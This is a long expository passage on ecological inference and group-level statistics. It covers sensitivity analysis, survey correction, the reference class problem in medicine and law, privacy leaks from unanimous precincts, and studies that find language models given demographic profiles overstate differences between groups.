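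A straight line is not good evidence that Goodman regression's assumption holds. In the running example, both groups' assumed true rates rise equally from area 1 to area 2. If hundreds of areas followed the same pattern, these equal contextual effects would leave them on a straight line, and Goodman regression would still overstate the gap between the groups.

McCartan and Kuriwaki warn that the test may have little power to detect violations, and that it does not measure how much bias those violations cause. Elff and colleagues (2008), in *Ignoramus Ignorabimus On Uncertainty in Ecological Inference*, object more generally that the data needed to test such assumptions are missing. They discuss a comparison of 13 versions of a Bayesian model on party registration in Louisiana, and question whether the version that did best would also do best on other data.

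### How strong a missing characteristic would have to be

A sensitivity analysis asks how badly the assumption would have to fail to change the conclusion. McCartan and Kuriwaki adapted theirs from research on cause and effect. They suppose that coarsening at random would hold if the analyst could also control for one more characteristic, which nobody has measured. The error from leaving it out is then limited by

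|bias| ≤ *ρ* × *S* × *C*ᵧ × *C*ₐ

- *S* comes from the data. It is the typical distance of areas from the regression's predictions, multiplied by the square root of the average squared weight.
- *C*ᵧ² is the share of the remaining variation in overall preferences that the missing characteristic would explain.
- *C*ₐ measures how closely the missing characteristic is related to group shares. Very roughly, its square is *R*²/(1 − *R*²), where *R*² is the share of the remaining variation in group A's share that the characteristic would explain.
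- *ρ* is a correlation that measures how well these two relationships line up. Setting it to 1 gives the worst case.

Suppose areas typically lie 5 points from the predictions and the average squared weight is 4, so that *S* is 10 points. A characteristic that explained 20% of the remaining variation in both preferences and group shares could then cause a bias of at most 10 × 0.45 × 0.5, or about 2 points. If it explained half of each, the bias could reach 7 points. For a small group with an average squared weight of 75, even a characteristic that explained 20% of each could cause a bias of nearly 10 points. If the missing characteristic follows group shares almost exactly, *C*ₐ grows without limit, so the analysis cannot rule out a large bias in cases like ticket splitting, where a group's behaviour changes with its own share.

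The robustness value summarises this in one number. In the pollution study, non-white people earning under $20,000 appeared to breathe air with 2 micrograms more fine particles per cubic metre than white people with similar incomes. The robustness value for this difference was 0.031, so a missing characteristic that explained less than 3.1% of the remaining variation in both pollution and the weights could not account for the whole difference. That threshold is low, so the estimate is fragile.

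The analyst can judge whether such a characteristic is likely to exist by leaving out each measured characteristic in turn and calculating how much bias an unmeasured one of similar strength could cause. In the pollution study, one as strong as education, poverty, population density or urban location would probably not change the sign of the difference, but one as strong as latitude and longitude could cause a bias close to 40 micrograms, twenty times the estimate.

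This comparison leads to opposite conclusions about two of the voting cases. For the Wallace vote, the estimate put white support about 10 points below everyone else's. A missing characteristic as strong as the state a county belongs to could bias that estimate by nearly 100 points, so even an analyst who knew nothing else about 1968 would have good reason to distrust it. In North Carolina, a missing characteristic as strong as any of the measured ones would add less than 10 points of bias, far too little to eliminate the large estimated gap between Black and white voters. Kuriwaki and McCartan therefore remain confident that party registration there is racially polarised.

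The analysis was right about the direction in North Carolina, but the estimated gap was still around 10 points too large. So whatever the controls missed was at least as important as any single characteristic they included. McCartan and Kuriwaki stress that an unmeasured characteristic can be stronger than any measured one.

### Asking a small random sample

A survey can supply the missing information, so that the company in the running example doesn't have to rely on assumptions. Suppose it asks 100 randomly chosen members of group A whether they prefer short answers, and 59 say yes. The 95% margin of error is about ±10 points, which gives a range about 20 points wide. The totals alone left a range 40 points wide, however many users they covered. Because the two groups' rates must sum to 100% in this example, the survey also gives an estimate of 41% for group B, with the same margin.

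A sample of 100 members is just as precise for a group that makes up 5% of users in every market, even though the totals usually rule out no value for such a group. But if the company doesn't know who belongs to the group, it would have to contact about 2,000 users at random to find 100 members.

*Strategies for monitoring and evaluation of resource-limited national antiretroviral therapy programs* compares grouped and individual data using the records of 82,877 HIV patients. An analysis that combined the patients into 1,518 groups by clinic and quarter understated differences by sex and stage of disease. It also suggested that the risk of a bad outcome changed linearly with age, while the individual records showed a U shape. A sample of 5,000 individual patients, selected partly by outcome, gave results consistent with the full records.

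Totals can still make a survey more efficient. Glynn, Wakefield and colleagues (2008) show in *Alleviating linear ecological bias and optimal design with subsample data* that adding individual data can eliminate the bias of ecological inference where a linear model is appropriate, and that researchers can use the totals to choose whom to sample. When they applied this to the effect of a college degree on wages, small, well-chosen samples combined with totals gave more precise estimates than a simple random sample. Interviews add least where the bounds are already tight, as they are for a group that makes up nearly all of an area. *Design Issues in Small-Area Studies of Environment and Health* reports that proposed sample sizes for such studies range from 10–50 people to 100–150.

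*Exit polling and racial bloc voting* (Greiner and Quinn, 2010) combines exit polls with precinct totals. On election day in November 2008, 400 pollsters from 11 universities questioned voters at 39 polling places in Boston. The model treats the inner cells of each precinct's table as unknown counts. The interviews show which cells some voters belong to, and the full counts must still add up to the precinct's totals. Because the model assumes that precincts are somewhat alike, the interviews also improve estimates for precincts where nobody was interviewed.

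Using only the poll or only the totals, Greiner and Quinn could say little about how Asian Americans had voted on a ballot question about marijuana, and could not easily distinguish Hispanic from white voters. The combined model let them do both. In their simulations, it always did better than the totals alone, and it did better than the survey alone unless contextual effects were severe. Even then, they thought it was probably the better choice, depending on how segregated the groups were and whether the analyst cared more about the estimate or its margin of error.

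### Samples that are not random

The margin of ±10 points assumes that everyone in group A is equally likely to answer. Suppose instead that the company invites all its users to respond, and 10% of those who like short answers do, compared with 15% of the rest. If group A's true rate is 59%, only 49% of its respondents will say they prefer short answers. If group A has a million members, the company would get about 120,000 responses and still be 10 points off, which is the typical error of a random sample of 24. *Comments on “Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples”* describes the general method, which defines a biased sample's effective size as the size of the random sample with the same average squared error.

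Totals can reveal such a bias and sometimes help correct it. With the same response rates in group B, the survey estimate for that group would be 32%, when the true share preferring short answers is 41%. The estimates for the two groups would average about 40%, but the company knows that the true overall share is 50%. Multiplying the odds of preferring short answers by 1.5 in both groups brings the average back to 50% and recovers both true rates.

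That correction works because the bias is the same in both groups. If only group A's responses are biased, the survey gives 49% for A and 41% for B. Applying the same correction to both groups to restore the average of 50% gives 54% and 46%, a gap of 8 points instead of the true 18. Compared with each area's totals, the survey is about 2 points too low in area 1 and 8 points too low in area 2, where group A is the majority, which suggests that group A's responses are the biased ones. But this is another ecological inference, since the pattern could also arise if everyone in area 2 who likes short answers were less willing to fill in surveys.

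Niitsoo, Rebane and Jüristo (2026) face this problem in *A Unified Bayesian Model for Voter Turnout Estimation*, which estimates turnout in Estonia's 2023 parliamentary election. People interested in politics are more likely both to vote and to answer surveys, and some respondents say they voted when they did not. One model combines a survey, census counts and official turnout, with a single correction for exaggerated turnout in the survey. It takes the overall level of turnout from the official totals and the differences between groups from the survey. A second model also estimates how strongly voting is related to answering the survey.

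The data cannot fully separate false reports of voting from a higher response rate among voters, because both raise reported turnout in the survey. The second model therefore relies on prior beliefs, such as that the response rate is probably around 7% and that over-reporting is far more likely than under-reporting. It did much better than existing methods in simulations with strong selection, but was sensitive to influences on survey response that it left out. On the Estonian data, the simpler model performed about as well as the best existing method. Niitsoo and colleagues found only a modest improvement from the second model, and that improvement depended on the prior beliefs they had chosen.

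## From a group rate to one person's preference

Suppose a company knows exactly what share of each group prefers short answers, but all it knows about a new user is their group. How useful the group rate is depends on how much people in the same group disagree and on what the company has to decide.

### The variance share

Give each user who prefers short answers a 1 and everyone else, who prefers long ones, a 0. If a share *p* of all users prefer short answers, these numbers have a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). That is 0.25 when users are evenly divided and 0 when they all agree. The law of total variance splits this figure into a part between groups and a part within them. If group *j* has a share *w*ⱼ of the users and a rate of *p*ⱼ, then

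*p*(1 − *p*) = Σ *w*ⱼ(*p*ⱼ − *p*)² + Σ *w*ⱼ*p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ)

The sum of squared differences, the between-group part, measures how far the group rates lie from the overall rate. The other sum measures how much members of the same group disagree. The variance share, *η*², is the between-group part divided by the total of the two sums. It is 0 when all groups have the same rate and 1 when members of each group all agree but the groups differ from one another. Robinson's formula uses the same quantity, with areas in place of groups.

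In the running example, Goodman regression put the group rates at 67% and 33%, each about 17 points from the overall 50%. Squaring that distance gives 0.028, which is 11% of the total variance of 0.25. With the neighbourhood model's rates of 56% and 44%, the share is 1.4%. Shares in real data can be just as low. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found that Americans' political views explained about 10% of the variation in their attitudes to gender roles and 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks.

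### How often the majority's choice is right

A system that knows only a user's group will be right most often if it gives everyone in the group what most members want. If 70% of a group prefer short answers and the rest prefer long ones, giving everyone short answers is right for 70%. Giving short answers to a random 70% and long answers to the rest would match the group's split, but it would be right for only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

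With two groups of equal size and an overall rate of one half, the variance share determines the accuracy. The two rates must lie equally far above and below one half, at ½ + *d* and ½ − *d*. Whichever answer a group's majority prefers, a share ½ + *d* of the group prefers it, so that is the accuracy. The between-group variance is *d*² and the total is ¼, which makes *η*² equal to 4*d*² and *d* equal to half of √*η*². Therefore

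accuracy = (1 + √*η*²) / 2

A variance share of 11% gives an accuracy of 67%, and a share of 1.4% gives 56%. Without group data, any single choice for everyone is right for 50% of people. An accuracy of 90% would require a variance share of 64%, with group rates of 90% and 10%.

In this case √*η*² equals the gap between the two group rates. The same data can therefore make group membership seem almost irrelevant when reported as an 11% share of variance, or decisive when reported as a 33-point gap. Choosing a default for each group satisfies 17 more users in every hundred than a single default would, but still fails the other 33.

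The formula does not hold for groups of unequal size, where a small group can gain a lot from personalisation even if the variance share is low. Suppose 5% of users belong to a group in which only 12% prefer short answers, while 52% of everyone else prefers them. The overall rate is 50% and the variance share is about 3%. If the system switches from giving everyone short answers to giving the small group long ones, overall accuracy rises only from 50% to 53.8%, but accuracy for the small group rises from 12% to 88%.

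All these figures assume that the company knows the group rates. If it has only the totals in the running example, the Duncan–Davis bounds put group A's rate, *a*, between 40% and 80%, and group B's rate is always 1 − *a*. Giving group A short answers and group B long ones is right for a share *a* of each group, so it could suit anywhere from 40% to 80% of users. One default for everyone suits 50%, so personalising by group may do worse than not personalising at all. Choosing by area avoids this risk, because the company knows from the totals that long answers suit 60% of users in area 1 and short answers suit 60% in area 2.

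### Differences that do not change the choice

Even a large, well-measured difference between groups can be irrelevant to a decision. If 80% of one group and 65% of another prefer short answers, most people in each group prefer them. Both groups should then get short answers, provided that wrongly giving a short answer is as bad as wrongly giving a long one. If the groups are the same size, this is right for 72.5% of users, and knowing a user's group would not raise that figure.

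The true rates assumed earlier for the running example have the same property. The groups differ by 10 points in each area, but most members of both want long answers in area 1 and short answers in area 2. So once the company knows a user's area, knowing the user's group doesn't change the best choice.

The two kinds of mistake are often not equally bad. A user who wants a long answer and gets a short one may miss an important warning, whereas a user who wants a short answer and gets a long one may only lose a minute. Suppose a wrongly short answer is *k* times as bad as a wrongly long one, which counts as 1. In a group with rate *p*, short answers have an average cost of *k*(1 − *p*) and long answers have an average cost of *p*. Short answers are better only if

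*p* > *k* / (*k* + 1)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold for giving short answers is 50%. If a wrongly short answer is three times as bad as a wrongly long one, the threshold is 75%, so the group at 80% should get short answers and the group at 65% should get long ones. This policy gives only 57.5% of users the length they prefer, compared with 72.5% if everyone gets short answers, but the average harm per user falls from 0.825 to 0.625, counting a wrongly long answer as 1. If a wrongly short answer is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90% and both groups should get long answers, although most people in both prefer short ones.

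### One user, many groups

A user belongs to many groups at once. The 58-year-old is over fifty, but may also be a nurse, live in a city and read on a phone. Suppose 70% of users over fifty prefer short answers and 40% of nurses do. Which rate applies to a 58-year-old nurse? Philosophers call this the reference class problem, which John Venn described in 1866.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem arises under all the main interpretations of probability, not just the one that defines it as a frequency within some class. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) draws on that argument to reject a popular solution, which is to treat the probability as a degree of belief instead of a physical tendency. The person who holds the belief still has to decide which facts about the individual should shape it.

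The two rates don't determine the rate for nurses over fifty. If nurses over fifty make up less than 30% of each group, all or none of them might prefer short answers, and both rates would still hold. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics, but there may be no single narrowest class. The company may have good figures for people over fifty and for nurses but not for nurses over fifty, and neither larger group contains the other.

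Narrower groups also have less data. Suppose a company surveys 10,000 users and records ten yes-or-no traits, each of which splits users evenly and independently of the others. There are 1,024 combinations of traits, with about ten users in each, so the margin of error for a typical combination is about ±31 points. With twenty traits there are over a million combinations, and nearly all are empty. If a description is detailed enough to fit only the 58-year-old, there are no statistics for it until that user has made some choices.

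*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that the problem becomes more manageable for someone who makes many predictions. Suppose one model gives each of 5,000 users a 70% chance of preferring short answers, and another gives each a 40% chance. The company can ask the users, count their replies and correct whichever model is wrong. But one user's reply could not settle whether that user's chance had been 70% or 40%, because either reply is possible under both models. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* also points out that a company cannot confirm it has found the right class by checking that the rate stays the same however it divides the members, because no finite dataset allows it to check every possible division.

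### Medical risks that leave out what the doctor can see

Doctors face the reference class problem whenever they know something about a patient that published risk figures leave out. Manski (2018), in *Credible ecological inference for medical decisions with personalized risk assessment*, treats this as a form of ecological inference. His example is a breast cancer calculator from the US National Cancer Institute that uses eight traits, including age, race and family history. For a 40-year-old white woman with no affected close relatives and a typical medical history, it gives a lifetime risk of 9.0%. The calculator does not use alcohol consumption, although heavy drinking is associated with a higher risk.

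Suppose the doctor asks about drinking. A national survey classed 3.4% of women as heavy drinkers, and Manski assumes that the share is the same among women like this patient. The Duncan–Davis bounds then put the risk between 5.8% and 9.3% for women who are not heavy drinkers. For heavy drinkers, the risk could be anything from 0 to 100%, so a doctor who learns that the patient drinks heavily has a precise figure only for the broader group.

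Doctors have usually either ignored the extra fact or judged its importance themselves. There is evidence for ignoring it. In 1989, the psychologists Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas. The formulas did better, even when the clinicians had additional information, partly because the clinicians gave that information too much weight.

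Manski accepts this finding but argues that it does not justify treating the published rate as the patient's own risk. The finding shows that clinicians are bad at combining facts in their heads, and software could combine the facts for them. The doctor would supply only the assumptions that seem safe, and the software would calculate the range of possible risks. If heavy drinking does not lower the risk, a heavy drinker's risk is at least 9%. If the risk for other women is also at least 8%, a heavy drinker's risk is at most 37%, because a higher figure would push the average above 9.0%.

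Sometimes the published average cannot be right for any patient once the doctor knows one more thing about them. In the life tables Manski used, 50-year-old Black men in the United States had an average of 26.6 years left to live and white men had 29.7. The tables did not break these figures down by blood pressure. About 43% of Black men and 33% of white men had high blood pressure. Goodman's constancy assumption, which here means that race makes no difference to life expectancy among men with the same blood pressure status, gives 41.0 years for men without high blood pressure and 7.3 for men with it. Both figures fall outside the bounds, so the assumption must be false.

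Manski instead assumed that men with high blood pressure do not live longer on average, and that white men live between 0 and 2.5 years longer than Black men with the same blood pressure status. For Black men, life expectancy is then 29.4 to 35.4 years without high blood pressure and 14.7 to 22.9 years with it. The published 26.6 lies outside both ranges. But these ranges depend heavily on the 2.5-year limit. Under that limit, high blood pressure shortens a Black man's life expectancy by at least 6.5 years, but with a limit of 3 years it might shorten it by only about one year.

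The doctor may not need a precise risk to choose a treatment. Manski considers a choice between monitoring a patient and treating aggressively, for example with preventive drugs or surgery. As with answer length, the relative costs of the two mistakes set a threshold:

*P*\* = *H* / (*H* + *B*)

*H* is the harm that aggressive treatment does to a patient who would have stayed healthy, and *B* is its benefit to a patient who would have become ill. Monitoring is better if the patient's risk is below the threshold *P*\*, and treatment is better if it is above. If the whole range of possible risks lies on one side of the threshold, the doctor can choose correctly without narrowing the range. For the same reason, short answers are a safe default for group A in area 2 of the running example if the two mistakes are equally bad.

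When the range crosses the threshold, Manski compares two rules. The maximin rule picks the option whose worst result is least bad, which here means acting on the highest possible risk. The minimax-regret rule minimises the largest possible loss compared with the best choice, which here means acting on the midpoint of the range. For the heavy drinker with a risk of 9% to 37%, the midpoint is about 23%. If the threshold were 20%, both rules would lead to treatment, while acting on the published 9% would lead to monitoring. If the threshold were 25%, maximin would still lead to treatment but minimax regret would not.

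The two rules also disagree about the running example. Suppose the company can either give everyone the same answers or give group A short answers and group B long ones. Maximin favours the single default, which is right for 50% of users, because going by group might be right for only 40%. Minimax regret favours going by group. If group A's rate were 80%, going by group would be right for 80% of users, so the single default would lose 30 points. Going by group can lose at most 20 points, which happens when group A's rate is 40% and the reverse policy would have been right for 60%.

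### Judging one person on statistics

Doctors routinely treat a patient based on what happened to similar patients. Manski (2020) points out in *Judicial and Clinical Decision-Making under Uncertainty* that courts typically may not convict a defendant on the grounds that similar people often commit the crime. Philosophers disagree about what justifies the difference.

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, imagines a Mrs Smith who crashes at night while swerving to avoid a taxi. She could not see its colour, but six in ten of the taxis in town that night belonged to Red Cab and the rest to Green Cab. A civil court needs only a probability above 50%, and the evidence gives 60%, yet most people feel uneasy about making Red Cab pay. In another case, two men independently shoot at a third, one firing 95 pellets and the other five, and a single pellet kills him. There is a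 95% chance that the pellet came from the first man, but Thomson expects readers to be just as reluctant to convict the first man of murder on that figure.

Thomson suggests that people find the evidence in these cases inadequate because it lacks the right causal connection to the fact in dispute. If a witness reports that the taxi looked red, its being red would explain the report. If Red Cab had given its drivers a drunken party that evening, the party would explain why one of its taxis was weaving across the road. Red Cab's share of the town's taxis has no such connection to the accident, but other statistics can have one. If the racial makeup of a firm's workforce differs sharply from that of the local population, an intention to discriminate would explain both that difference and the firm's rejection of a particular applicant.

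By this standard, knowing that 70% of users over fifty prefer short answers is like knowing Red Cab's share of the taxis. A user's request for a brief answer is more like the witness's report, because the user's preference explains the request. The distinction is harder to draw if age itself helps cause the preference, for instance because small print is tiring to read. Even then, a rate of 70% would leave it uncertain whether age had affected this particular user.

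Thomson explains the importance of causal evidence by comparing the taxi case to a lottery. Someone who holds five of a hundred tickets will probably lose, but a friend who knows only the odds does not know that the ticket holder will lose. If the friend's prediction comes true, that is partly luck. MIT OpenCourseWare notes on the article apply the same idea to courts: a correct verdict should not be just luck.

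Thomson also says that people need firmer grounds for claiming to know something when a mistake would be worse for the listener. Someone who remembers putting chicken in the fridge that morning can say it is there without checking, if the only risk is a wasted trip to the kitchen. This suggests that a 70% group rate could be enough reason to choose a short answer, especially if the system does not claim to know what the user wants. The same rate would be a poor reason to leave out a drug warning.

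Other philosophers think statistical judgements can be morally wrong even when little depends on them. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019), Rima Basu considers someone who believes, because of a diner's race, that the diner will tip badly. Basu argues that this belief wrongs the diner, even if the statistics support it and the diner does tip badly. A history of racism can make the evidence favour racist beliefs, so evidence is not a complete defence.

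In *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), Sarah Moss connects morality to knowledge more directly. She argues that when people form beliefs about someone, they often have a moral duty to keep in mind that the person may be an exception to the statistics. If they cannot rule that out, they do not know that the person fits the pattern, however common it is.

Benjamin Eidelson allows more use of statistics. In *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), he argues that treating people as individuals means giving reasonable weight to evidence of how they have shaped their own lives, and not judging them in ways that belittle their ability to make their own choices. On this view, a system could start the 58-year-old on short answers because of a group rate, but it would fail to treat them as an individual if it kept giving short answers after they had repeatedly asked for more detail.

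Defenders of statistical evidence, such as Frederick Schauer in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), reply that all evidence about individuals depends on generalisations. A court trusts a witness because people who see something in similar conditions are usually right about it. Thomson grants that some purely statistical evidence can make a claim more probable than eyewitness testimony does. If a company knows that 70% of a group prefers short answers but picks answer lengths at random to avoid generalising, it will be wrong for half the group instead of 30%.

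A group rate is evidence about each member, as this reply claims. The evidence is sound if the system is calibrated, meaning, for example, that 70% of the users it gives a 70% chance of having a preference do have it. But a system can be calibrated without distinguishing between users. In the running example, a system that gave every user a 50% chance of preferring short answers would be perfectly calibrated. A system can also be calibrated for people over fifty as a group and badly wrong about the nurses among them.

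Calibration does not answer Thomson or Basu either, because neither objects that the probability is inaccurate. Their objections are weak against a default answer length that the user can easily change, but much stronger against a system that uses someone's race to estimate how much that person will understand.

### Unanimous groups

When everyone in a group gives the same answer, the group's total reveals each member's answer. Election results sometimes expose votes this way. American ballots carry no names, but in almost every state a public voter file lists who voted, usually with their address. *Privacy Violations in Election Results* (Kuriwaki, Lewis and Morse, 2023) gives the example of a precinct where ten people vote in person and all ten choose Donald Trump. Anyone can look up their names and know how each voted for president.

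A nearly unanimous result can also reveal votes to a lone dissenter. If 19 of a precinct's 20 postal voters choose Trump and one chooses Joe Biden, the Biden voter can work out that the other 19 voted for Trump. An outsider can only give each of the 20 a 95% chance of having done so.

Unanimity is much more common in small groups. If each of *N* voters independently has a probability *q* of choosing one candidate and 1 − *q* of choosing the other, the expected number of voters whose choice the result reveals is

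*N*(*q*ᴺ + (1 − *q*)ᴺ)

With *q* at 70%, this is about 1.1 for a group of three voters and less than 0.01 for a group of 22. Real neighbours often vote alike, so unanimous results can be more common than the formula implies.

Kuriwaki and colleagues measured the risk with ballot records from Maricopa County, Arizona, where almost 2.1 million people voted in 2020. They counted how many voters would have their choice revealed in at least one of roughly 60 contests under different ways of reporting the results.

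| Results reported by | Voters with a revealed choice | Share of all voters |
|---|---|---|
| Precinct | 19 | 0.0009% |
| Precinct and voting method | 1,088 | 0.05% |
| Individual ballot | 3,492 | 0.17% |

Individual ballots reveal more because each record shows the precinct, the voting method and the set of contests on the ballot, which together divide voters into smaller groups. Most of the exposed voters had cast unusual kinds of ballot, such as provisional ones, which officials use when someone's eligibility is in doubt. The Fulcrum reports that New York City's elections board released ballot records from a primary without merging the smallest precincts with larger ones. If only one person had voted in a precinct, anyone could match the ballot to that voter's name.

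A company that publishes its users' preferences by age, job and postcode could expose people in the same way. Smaller groups make the estimated rates less reliable, but they are also more likely to be unanimous. Withholding figures for very small groups reduces the risk but does not remove it. A rule that hid groups of fewer than ten would still have revealed the votes of the ten people who all chose Trump.

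## How language models use a demographic profile

A company without a table of group rates can still personalise by group. It can give a language model a demographic profile of the user, such as "a 58-year-old nurse who lives in a city", and have the model predict what such a person wants. The model may also infer these traits from the user's messages.

A language model learns to predict the next word from a very large body of text, including survey reports, interviews and forum posts. When a profile comes before a question, the model is more likely to give answers that tend to follow similar descriptions. Chen and colleagues think models turn a profile into a "typical" response.

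In effect, the model looks up a group rate. Even an accurate rate would not show what the 58-year-old wants, and the rates a model learns from text are far from accurate, because some groups write much more than others and some opinions spread more easily. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) adds that the training that turns a model into a chatbot may filter out views that real people hold. If a survey included no nurses over fifty, its table would show an empty cell for them, but a model gives a fluent answer for any combination of traits.

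### Why a model may give only the most common answer

Li and colleagues offer a short proof that a model can lose the disagreement within a group. Suppose people give several different answers in proportions *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, with *p*₁ the largest, and training rewards the model for matching a person whose answer it doesn't know. If the model gives answer *i* with probability *q*ᵢ, its chance of a match is

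Σ *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ ≤ *p*₁ Σ *q*ᵢ = *p*₁

The inequality holds because no proportion is larger than *p*₁, and the last step follows because the probabilities sum to 1. The model reaches the maximum by always giving the most common answer.

If a model always gives a group's most common answer, it misrepresents the group. Suppose 55% of group A and 45% of group B prefer short answers to long ones, and the groups are the same size. Group membership then explains 1% of the variation in real users' preferences. But the model would represent everyone in group A as preferring short answers and everyone in group B as preferring long ones, so group membership would explain all of the variation.

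Li and colleagues proposed this as a hypothesis after OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1 models gave far less varied answers than real Americans on abortion and immigration. Predicting text doesn't itself create this pressure, because a model predicts best by matching the real proportions, but the later training may create it. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Hu and colleagues that fits this account. Models with the later training did best on tasks where people mostly agreed, and models without it did best where people were divided.

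### Four models against a lookup table

In July 2026, Chen and colleagues tested whether a model given a profile predicts a person's answers better than a plain table of group rates does. They used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Ten questions came from the General Social Survey, which asks Americans about topics such as trust, abortion and gun laws. Another 16, on topics such as corruption, immigration and religion, came from the World Values Survey in 63 countries.

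For each question, the model had to predict the answers of about 100 respondents, each from that person's profile. The American profiles listed age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party. The international ones listed age group, sex, education, country and whether the person lived in an urban or rural area.

Chen and colleagues built the lookup table from half of the real respondents and tested it on the other half. The table predicts the most common answer among people with the same traits. When it lacks data for that group, it uses a broader group or everyone.

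| Exact answers predicted | General Social Survey | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 58.9% | 38.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 17.9% |

No model beat the table on either survey. In a second version of the test, the models gave a probability for each answer, and the most probable one counted as the prediction. Sonnet then tied with the table on the American questions but was still 11 points behind on the international ones. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, beat the table on the American questions with 62.2%.

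Strict scoring makes the international results look worse than they are, because many of those questions use a ten-point scale and a prediction of 6 counts as wrong if the person said 7. The table's predictions were off by 1.74 points on average, and the best model's by 1.83.

The table also had the advantage of containing other people's real answers to the same question. A company that has already surveyed its users about answer length has such a table and should use it. If nobody has asked the question before, there is no table, and the test doesn't show how useful a model would be.

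Unlike a table, a model can also change its predictions in response to irrelevant changes in the prompt. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, about 10% of the Claude models' predictions on the American questions changed. Rewriting the profile as a sentence changed about 9%, while running an identical prompt twice changed only 1% to 3%.

### Exaggerated differences between groups

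The models also greatly overstated how much people's traits explain their attitudes. In the models' answers, political views explained 60% to 69% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles, compared with about 10% among real Americans. For confidence in banks, they explained as much as 67%, compared with about 1.5%. If two groups of equal size were split evenly overall on a yes-or-no question, explaining 10% of the variation would mean a gap of 32 percentage points between the groups, and explaining 65% would mean a gap of 81 points.

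These two questions are extreme cases. Across all the questions and traits, the models typically overstated the variance share by 3 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model, survey and prompt. (This excludes one run in which 85% of the answers were unusable.) The small sample size may account for some of the smaller overstatements. With 100 simulated people, seven political categories would appear to explain about 6% of the variation on average even if politics made no difference, but chance cannot explain a figure above 60%.

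Always giving the most common answer would produce this kind of exaggeration, but it can't be the only cause, because Sonnet exaggerated about as much when it gave a probability for every answer. Its estimates of the group rates must themselves have been too far apart. Sonnet also exaggerated more than Haiku, a smaller and less capable model.

The problem persists in a much newer model. Park, Zou and colleagues simulated 1,052 real Americans in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), and have since repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5. The average correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.26 among the real people and 0.57 in simulations that used only a demographic profile. Squaring these correlations suggests that ideology explains roughly 7% of the variation in attitudes among the people and 32% in the simulations.

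Chen and colleagues also found that a company using Sonnet to find its target segment, the group that holds some attitude most strongly, would have chosen the wrong one in 50% of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. A wrong choice matters little when the leading segments are nearly level, so these rates overstate the practical damage. More worryingly, the models produced false divisions. In up to 41% of the international comparisons, real groups differed by no more than 10 points while the model's groups differed by at least 25. On whether governments or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, the real gap between education levels was under 5 points and the model's was 74.

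The voting estimates for North Carolina also exaggerated a gap, but an analyst could check them against each precinct's totals. A language model's group rates don't have to average out to any known total.

### Giving the model hundreds of a person's answers

Because a profile reveals so little about one person, a developer might add more of that person's own history. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, using "digital twins", language models that each imitate one real person. Each twin used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and had the person's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic choices. The researchers then ran 19 new studies, on subjects such as privacy and hiring algorithms, and compared people with their twins on 164 outcomes.

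| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833. Random answers score 0.629, so the useful range is roughly 0.629 to 1. The correlation measures whether people who give higher answers than others have twins that also give higher answers. It is 0.080 even when the model has no information about the person, because participants in some studies saw different versions of a question.

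Adding the 500 answers to the demographic traits did not detectably improve accuracy, but it raised the correlation by about a third. Peng and colleagues explain how the two measures can differ using an example of two people who have similar demographics and rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. The model might answer 3 for both from demographics alone, and 3 and 5 with the full history. Each answer is one point off in both cases, so accuracy is the same, but with the full history the model puts the two people in the right order. On one real outcome of this kind, the correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555 while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

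Predictions that rank users in the right order can be valuable for personalisation, even if the values are wrong. If a system's predictions are all one point too high, the developer can discover this from a small survey and subtract a point. This kind of correction cannot distinguish between two users who get the same prediction.

Still, a correlation of 0.197 is weak, corresponding to about 4% of the variation in people's answers. The best result from the other models and settings that Peng and colleagues tried was 0.232. The twins with full histories also answered more like the demographics-only twins than like the real people, which Peng and colleagues see as a sign of stereotyping. Some of that similarity is unavoidable, since both sets of predictions come from the same model and lack the randomness of human answers.

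In Germany, a longer history helped much more. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from a long-running household survey, using three models that anyone can download. Giving the twins the full survey history instead of 38 demographic facts raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points on average and the correlation by 0.22. The best correlation was 0.59. Kinzinger and Hartmann picked their test questions at random from the same survey, so many probably resembled questions the twins already had answers to, whereas the Columbia twins had to predict responses to entirely new studies.

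### Interviews, and what the scores mean

Park and colleagues reported a much more encouraging result with simulations based on interviews. An AI interviewed each participant for about two hours about their life and opinions. A language model then read the transcript and answered 177 General Social Survey questions as that person. In the original 2024 version, these simulations scored 0.85, compared with 0.71 for simulations given only age, gender, race and political ideology.

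The 0.85 is a ratio, not the share of answers that were right. The simulations matched 69% of people's answers, and Park and colleagues divided this by 81%, the share of their own earlier answers that participants matched when they retook the survey two weeks later. This adjustment is reasonable, since no method can reliably predict an answer that the person changes at random, but it makes the score harder to compare with others.

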